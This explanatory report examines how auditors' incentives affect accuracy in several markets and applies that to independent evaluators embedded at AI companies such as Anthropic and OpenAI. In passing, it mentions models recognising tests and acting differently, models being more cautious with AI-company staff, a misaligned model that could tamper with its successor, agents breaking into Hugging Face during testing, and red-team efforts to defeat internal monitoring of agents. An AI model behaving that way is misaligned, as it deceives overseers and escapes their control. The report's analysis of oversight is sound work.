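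Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a testing station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7 per cent of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every hundred failures. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. New stations, which still had to win customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

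The New York effect is small, perhaps because most stations there already had competitors. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. The study used 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. After a new firm arrived, the emissions pass rate at existing stations rose from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent, so those stations failed about half as many polluting cars.

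The rise was sharpest in areas that had previously had only one firm, and further competitors added little to it, as in the invented example above. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they too found almost no effect. Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent at monitoring sites in areas that gained a competitor, so the lenient tests probably made the air worse.

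Testers can also weaken a stricter rule. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. So many owners are unlikely to have repaired their cars in time.

Credit ratings involve much larger sums. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and a higher rating lets it borrow more cheaply. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch Ratings, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve the ratings.

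Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch had gained different amounts of market share. As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default on their debt. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

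Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have both attracted it and made ratings less accurate. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations. For example, if defaults had become harder to predict in those industries, companies' accounts should also have become worse at predicting them, but they did not. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) still reopened the question because of doubts about what had driven Fitch's growth. The ratings evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from Gujarat or Chile.

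Audits of factories that supply international brands allow a more direct test of whether it matters who pays. The brand usually decides which factories to audit and whether it or the factory pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examined 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Auditors looked for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. The study followed the same factories over time so that differences between good and bad factories would not be mistaken for an effect of who paid.

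Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, with an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They also reported 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, perhaps because people are reluctant to criticise someone they know. Who paid was not random, so a factory's conditions could have differed between the audits it paid for and those the brand paid for.

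An 8 per cent difference is much smaller than the 80 per cent fall in false passes in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but the gap may also exist because most of the factories behind the 8 per cent figure probably had little say in who audited them, so strict auditors had less reason to fear losing the work. If so, letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than having the company pay the auditor.

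### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Companies pay auditors for reports that others will trust, so an auditor known for false reports should soon lose its clients. Thomas McGuire, a former executive at Moody's, said in 1995 that the agency was driven mainly by "preserving our track record". Covitz and Harrison, whose study Becker and Milbourn cite, examined Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

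The loss from getting caught, *L*, includes the damage to the auditor's reputation. Reputation therefore does most to keep an auditor honest when the auditor has a lot of future business to lose and people soon notice its mistakes. Becker and Milbourn explain their results in a similar way, arguing that Fitch's growth reduced the future profits that Moody's and S&P could expect from a good reputation. Investors are also slow to learn which agency was right, because a bond may not fall due for ten or twenty years after its first rating.

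Competition can improve accuracy where the people who rely on a judgement also pay for it. Becker and Milbourn point to studies that found good effects from competition among analysts who forecast companies' results for investors. Those investors pay for the forecasts indirectly and find out within months whether they were right. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

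A second competitor can also help in some markets. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurance companies until S&P began to rate them too, and the ratings then became more informative, according to another study that Becker and Milbourn cite. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* examined ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. Ratings from S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained ground but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

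The evidence supports relying on an auditor's reputation when mistakes come to light quickly, when the users of a report can reward accuracy, or when a regulator watches the auditors. A famous name alone is little reason for trust, as the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal showed.

### AI developers that choose their auditors

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private checkers that a government approves. The law professor Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Dean Ball, another advocate, compares his version to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

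AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the progress of plans for independent verification organisations (IVOs). In July 2026, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. A Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme. A California bill to shield certified developers from some lawsuits failed this year, and Virginia is studying the idea. The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, and proposes mandatory insurance instead.

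Defenders of IVOs reply that legislators and government agencies understand the newest AI systems less well than the developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and would compete to set better standards. The point about expertise is persuasive, since a regulator that can't tell a good test from a bad one can't write a good rule about it. But it supports using private experts, which a government could do without letting developers choose among them.

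The claim about competition is weaker. Companies compete by giving customers what they want, and in New York and Chile the customers wanted to pass. Some AI developers may want a strict verifier because they fear an accident or hope to impress cautious buyers, but the problem is the developers that don't, which have the most to hide. As an article in Fortune (2026) argues, the public can't independently tell careful AI companies from mediocre ones, so a developer gains little from choosing the stricter of two licensed verifiers.

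Licensing verifiers helps if the government can find out which ones deserve to lose their licences and is willing to revoke them. Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and the regulator received all their reports but could not tell from them which readings were false. Under the Illinois law, the state attorney general will receive a copy of each audit and could have the same difficulty.

The legal benefits of a certificate also affect the incentives of developers and verifiers. California's failed bill would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, making a certificate more valuable and increasing what a developer stood to gain from a lenient verifier. In Connecticut, certification will help a company in court without fully protecting it. An injured person's lawyers could then try to show that the verifier had done poor work, which would give the verifier another reason to be careful.

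There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could depend heavily on each one. In the invented example, an auditor with three equal clients, any of which would leave after a bad report, makes more money by reporting honestly only if the detection rate is above 33 per cent. With 15 clients, the most that one audit team in Gujarat could take on, the threshold is 7 per cent. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients could more easily afford to lose one AI developer, unless it also hoped to sell that developer other services.

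An honest auditor can still lose control of its findings if the client decides what to publish. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the conflicting accounts of that audit as an example of what can happen when the company controls publication. The paper also describes how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method. The test did not address the legal disputes over how Clearview had collected its photographs. The Illinois law partly deals with this problem by requiring developers to publish their auditors' reports, though they may delete some material.

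A lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch than a lenient auditor in Gujarat. A second team could check some results by rerunning tests on the same version of a model, such as a test of how often a filter blocks requests for help with a weapon. But much of an AI audit consists of judgements on which two honest auditors could disagree, such as whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety plan. An auditor who wants to keep a client can choose an easier test, or describe a serious weakness as an opportunity for improvement, without inventing a number. Nobody has yet measured how often AI auditors do this, and the first yearly audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028.

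## How independent are the outside evaluators of the leading AI companies?

AI companies can influence evaluators they don't pay. The non-profit evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Some evaluators employ people who used to work for AI companies or have friends there. Evaluators also depend on donations, and at least one of the field's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties began to matter more in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies.

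### Access in place of a fee

METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have also given it free tokens, the units they use to measure use of their models. The tokens save METR some money, but the access matters far more to it. An evaluator funded by donations would protect its future access by giving a false pass, just as a paid auditor protects its future fees. Donations cannot replace that access. If an evaluator studies four companies and one shuts it out after a harsh report, it loses a quarter of its material.

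Money reduces some pressures on evaluators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than eight times its 2025 budget, so it could pay its staff for years without any company's goodwill. A company that shuts out a critical evaluator also risks losing trust, because customers and officials will wonder what it is hiding if they learn why the evaluator left.

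METR's published reviews are the best evidence of how it behaves under this pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR (2026) replied in May that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Anthropic did not cut METR off, and three months later METR's staff were working inside the company.

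METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported it. METR had also agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, and it did so again in November 2026. METR is evidently willing to criticise a company's reasoning in public, but nobody knows how Anthropic would react if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

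### How evaluators came to work inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a model internally for a long time before release, when a misaligned model could tamper with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, and an outsider can't judge those from the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has a motive to argue this. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, because OpenAI's agents broke in during OpenAI's own testing.

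Models can still recognise a test when evaluators work inside the company. Researchers at Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, gave models the same task but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. An evaluator who appears to be an employee may therefore see more cautious behaviour than a customer would.

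Evaluators first tried short visits. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and employees of METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed new weaknesses.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly, which someone would have to verify. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team from an organisation such as METR. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how the company trained its models. Amodei compared the team to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement even if no other company followed. OpenAI's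 chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, according to Mowshowitz.

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

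- **Independence:** No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.
- **Variety:** Each company should admit several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.
- **Openness:** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
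- **Protection:** A company should not be able to punish an unflattering report by suing the evaluator or ending its funding.
- **Access:** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk staff see, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The letter's signatories included staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. They would do much of the work the letter calls for, so they stand to benefit from good terms and also know enough to say what those terms should be.

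On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consultancy Accenture will test its models and safeguards. This arrangement is in tension with the letter's first condition. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when its clients trust the models it is testing. Anthropic's planned investment averages $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its best six months of fundraising.

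Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed in October and announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, that SecureBio was also evaluating Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees may not make the whole firm dependent, but the jobs of the team doing the evaluations could still depend on those fees.

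### What the agreements allow

The table compares two of OpenAI's four November agreements to the one METR has with Anthropic. It is based on Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
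|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove confidential material, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may request the same kind of redactions, with the same limit | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
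| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results from models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the internal messages in which employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might discourage employees from raising complaints about their managers.

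OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which no law required, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

Apollo's agreement also limits how it can use what employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the leads outsiders are least likely to find on their own.

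The ban on publishing results from internal-only models may be a more serious limit for Transluce. If it finds that such a model deceives its users, it can tell only OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The public would learn nothing about the period before release, when Apollo thinks some of the worst dangers may arise. Transluce will still publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

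For now, METR's access at OpenAI covers only one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. But within that run, METR can sample saved copies of the model from different points and decide for itself what to look for.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has already published one assessment based on deep access to Anthropic. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, because a company whose models improve themselves too quickly could lose control of them. METR's staff worked there from 12 August 2026, a month before Amodei's proposal, to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them figures on its training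 runs, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

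Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that was not already public. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had kept the right to disclose these redactions, and the report does so in its opening lines and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

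Outsiders can therefore test only some of METR's conclusions. They can compare the estimated speed-up with published benchmark scores. But according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Without that analysis, the public has to take METR's word for this conclusion. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

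Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A company has a commercial reason to do this, and also a safety reason if it wants the whole industry to slow down. Both reasons would lead Anthropic to redact the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Under the terms of the Forum's letter, a company could also protect critical intellectual property, so much of this evidence would probably have stayed secret anyway.

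The assessment produced a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR needed access to both versions to make the comparison, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

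Redactions increased as METR's access grew. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted risk report and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts in the published version, which METR found small and justified. The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on an internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. Anthropic made heavy cuts only in November, after METR had seen far more. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic was mainly protecting trade secrets, but three cases are too few to settle the matter.

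An evaluator's terms can differ from one assessment to the next. Four days after the November assessment, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a summary of METR's tests in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR (2026) also disclosed that it drafted this summary but that Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. The note on independence therefore helps customers who see METR's name in a system card decide how much weight to give it.

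### Former colleagues, friends and donors

The Forum has also written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. METR used the standard's checklist in the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the terms of its work at OpenAI. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined the standard in December and found several gaps (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026).

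The largest gap concerns jobs. AEF-1 asks whether the people doing an evaluation currently work for the company or a direct competitor. It does not ask about a job that somebody left last month, a finished consulting contract or an offer for next month. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples, which he traces to the evaluators' own publications or the people's own websites:

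- One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on how AI might persuade people, and whose name appears in the system card for its model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

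None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. METR disclosed the job talks itself, which was more than the checklist required. But someone who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason not to annoy it, whether or not the talks are disclosed. Taking that person off the team would have removed that motive. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators provide for cooling-off periods, which could partly address the problem.

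AEF-1 also does little to stop a competitor from influencing an evaluator. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it only requires disclosure if a rival owns shares in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now examines OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it profits when Goodfire does well, and it might also gain from bad news about OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and nothing in the public announcements suggests that it does.

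Donors' conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators. For example, Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes Moskovitz's money, funds Redwood, whose employee helped test OpenAI's monitoring. Moskovitz thus funds people who examine a competitor of a company he invested in. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but that rule alone would not exclude an investor who works elsewhere. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

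Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes the donor's personal profit, but it can give the charity a stake in the company's success, because a higher share price leaves it more to give away. The donors' goals do count in the evaluators' favour, since people who fund research on AI catastrophes presumably want to hear about dangers, and many have paid for work that embarrassed AI companies. Bak-Coleman answers that motives are irrelevant, and asks how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded the organisations that check oil companies.

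METR's conflict-of-interest policy sets a broader test than AEF-1's checklist. The test is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less if METR published the full details of its staff's conflicts. This can cover old jobs, job offers, friendships and donors. METR applies the test to itself, which is a weakness because its staff may trust their colleagues more than a stranger reasonably would.

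Gyges thinks METR fails any serious test of independence. METR acknowledges social ties, and it also works from a shared research centre that houses some AI companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and that under accountants' rules METR probably would too. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away METR's authority at any time.

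The last criticism is correct, and it points to the main flaw in Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. A supervisor has legal powers that the bank can't revoke, while METR depends on a promise and a contract. METR has written that it did not intend to claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. Its size also limits it, since two and a half people can study one question for eleven weeks but can't watch a whole company. Still, that team showed that Anthropic's public account of its progress was too cautious. Before that assessment appeared, Gyges described METR as no meaningful check at all, which is too strong if a check includes telling the public something the company had left out.

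### Can an insider remain an outsider?

Embedding evaluators in a company may create new friendships. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the companies' right to redact. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects commercial and political interests to determine what gets cut.

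The worry about friendship has some support from other industries. Auditors reported slightly fewer violations at factories they already knew, and the inspectors who worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant every day missed the corrosion there. Neither case proves familiarity was the cause.

But Chiodo also recognises that keeping evaluators away from employees would have a drawback. He says that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. An employee can explain which of a thousand tests the company relies on, or mention a problem that nobody wrote down. Short visits, such as Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, leave evaluators little time to befriend employees or learn from them. A company could instead rotate evaluators through a permanent post, so that the organisation keeps its knowledge while individuals move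 on before they become too comfortable.

Rotation requires many qualified people, and the field has few. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that nobody on it understands. Many people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at a frontier developer. If evaluators turned the 48-month disclosure period used by *PNAS* into a ban, they would lose recent recruits from those companies when the recruits' knowledge was most useful. A narrower rule, which would exclude fewer experts, could bar people from evaluating their own former employer for a few years and remove anyone who is discussing a job with the company under evaluation.

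With $1 billion to spend, Accenture can probably find and train more people who have no friends at Anthropic than METR can, but Anthropic would be paying for their work. METR takes no fee, but its staff know the people they evaluate. Using both would give Anthropic some protection if the two teams sometimes examined the same question separately and published their answers, because Accenture's fee and METR's friendships with Anthropic staff would be unlikely to distort both answers in the same way. The teams could still share one weakness, because each needs Anthropic's permission to come back.

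## Who decides who may audit AI, and by what standard?

Illinois will require AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants use that phrase for a specific set of rules they have been writing since the 1930s. AI auditors have no such rules yet, so somebody still has to decide what an AI audit consists of and who is qualified to do one. People in several occupations want the work, and lawmakers in California and elsewhere have begun to choose among those occupations.

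### How an occupation wins its work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott described a profession as a group that holds a "jurisdiction", meaning an accepted claim to a certain kind of work, which it usually has to win from another group. In the United States around 1900, for instance, clergymen and neurologists both treated people's personal troubles, and psychiatrists later took over much of the work. Abbott argued that sociologists had left out this rivalry when they described occupations becoming professions through a regular series of steps. In that earlier account, people started doing a job full-time, then founded schools and an association, and eventually obtained a licence and a code of ethics.

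Professional groups compete for control over a kind of work in the workplace, in public debate and in law. They rely on abstract knowledge that lets them describe a new problem as an example of one they already solve. An accountant can describe AI safety as a matter of internal controls, while a security specialist can describe it as a matter of keeping attackers out. The competition can also end with one group working under another, as nurses did under doctors, or with two groups dividing the work.

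Computer security offers a recent example. A cloud company that wants to show customers it protects their data often buys a SOC 2 report, which describes an examination of its security controls. Security specialists do much of the testing, but only a licensed accounting firm can sign the report, because the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the format. Accountants had rules on independence and a type of report that customers already trusted, though others knew more about computer security.

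### What each rival can check

Suppose a developer tells its customers that a filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help making a nerve agent, that the filter ran all year, and that only ten employees can switch it off. People in five occupations could check parts of this claim.

| Rival | What it could check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Whether records show that the filter ran every day | Whether the test behind the 99 per cent figure was any good |
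| Security assessors | Whether an intruder or an eleventh employee could switch the filter off | Whether the model behaves well when nobody is attacking it |
| Technical evaluators | Whether new kinds of request get past the filter | Whether the filter was on when nobody was testing it |
| Lawyers | Whether the claim satisfies the law and the company's contracts | Anything that requires a test |
| Safety engineers | What else would prevent the harm if the filter failed | How often the filter will fail, since AI has a short record of failures |

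Accountants' sampling methods are useful here. If the filter was off for ten days of the year, an auditor who examined the records of 60 days chosen at random would have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A technical evaluator would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to get past the filter to be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of requests get through. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the test, and a clever attacker would try other kinds.

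Lawyers owe loyalty and confidentiality to their clients, but an auditor's report is meant for people outside the company. Lawyers are therefore better suited to advising developers or auditors than to signing audits.

A good audit of a frontier developer would therefore need a mixed team. But whoever signs the report decides what to test, hires the other specialists and takes the blame for mistakes, so the occupations are mainly competing for that role.

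### What happened when accountants supervised themselves

Accountants won their most valuable work, auditing companies' published accounts, after the stock market crash of 1929. Congress was drafting a law to require these audits, and some senators wondered whether government auditors should do them. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, argued for private firms. When a senator asked him who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." The laws of 1933 and 1934 gave the work to independent accountants, and the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) largely left them to write their own auditing standards.

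From the late 1970s, the large accounting firms also reviewed one another's work every three years, under a board funded by the profession. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious at Enron, an energy company that hid its debts in partnerships it controlled. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from it in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other services. When an Andersen accounting specialist objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took the specialist off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Around the same time, a rival firm, Deloitte & Touche, completed its regular review and found Andersen's quality controls satisfactory.

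Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the whole firm could easily have afforded to lose the client, but the partner in charge of the account and the Houston office could not. This weakens the argument that a big accounting firm would be a safer auditor than a small evaluator because the big firm depends little on any single AI developer. The client's size relative to the people doing the audit may matter more than its size relative to the firm.

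In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers audit firms, writes the standards for audits of public companies, inspects completed audits and can fine or ban offenders. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and it is funded mostly by a levy on public companies, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors must now hire them, and auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

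The board's inspections seem to have improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors who could expect an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the comparison doesn't depend on the many other changes that followed Enron.

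But inspection has not made audits reliable. In 46 per cent of the audits that the board examined in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. KPMG also tried to game the inspections by hiring people from the board and obtaining confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case.

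### The credentials now on offer

An AI auditor can already get several certificates, but they cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, applies to the company under audit, and ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from July 2025, applies to the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It covers the skills a certifier's team must have, including AI expertise, and how much time the team should spend on an audit. The general rules bar a certifier from also consulting on the system it certifies.

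Other credentials are for individuals. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certificate for AI governance professionals. Anyone can earn it by passing a multiple-choice exam on AI, the laws that apply to it and how organisations manage its risks. ISACA, an association of information systems auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Candidates must already hold an auditing qualification, such as ISACA's own or an accountant's licence. Experience testing AI models is neither required nor accepted as a substitute.

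Accountants are also looking for technical partners. The AICPA has a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents and publishes a standard for them, AIUC-1. The partnership makes sense for both sides. It gives accountants, who have a trusted form of report, the tests for agents that they mostly lack, and it gives AIUC a long-established profession to apply those tests. As with SOC 2, technical people could end up doing the tests and accountants signing the result.

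The British government wants an AI assurance profession but is not yet restricting who can do the work. Its 2025 roadmap proposed a consortium of assurance firms, professional bodies and others to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need, as a basis for certifying or registering individuals later. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* treats training, standards and certification as useful for the field but not sufficient. A certificate doesn't give assurers the access they need to the systems they examine, nor does it give companies a reason to hire them.

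A good exam is also hard to write when experts still dispute the subject. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that there is little agreement on which AI risks matter most or how they might arise. An exam written in 2026 would probably reward knowledge of current laws and management standards, because those have settled answers.

### How California turned an idea into a law

Under Gillian Hadfield's plan for regulatory markets, governments would decide who may audit based on results instead of qualifications. A private regulator would get a licence only if it could show that it achieves what the government wants, such as keeping serious accidents below a maximum rate. Hadfield set out the idea for AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

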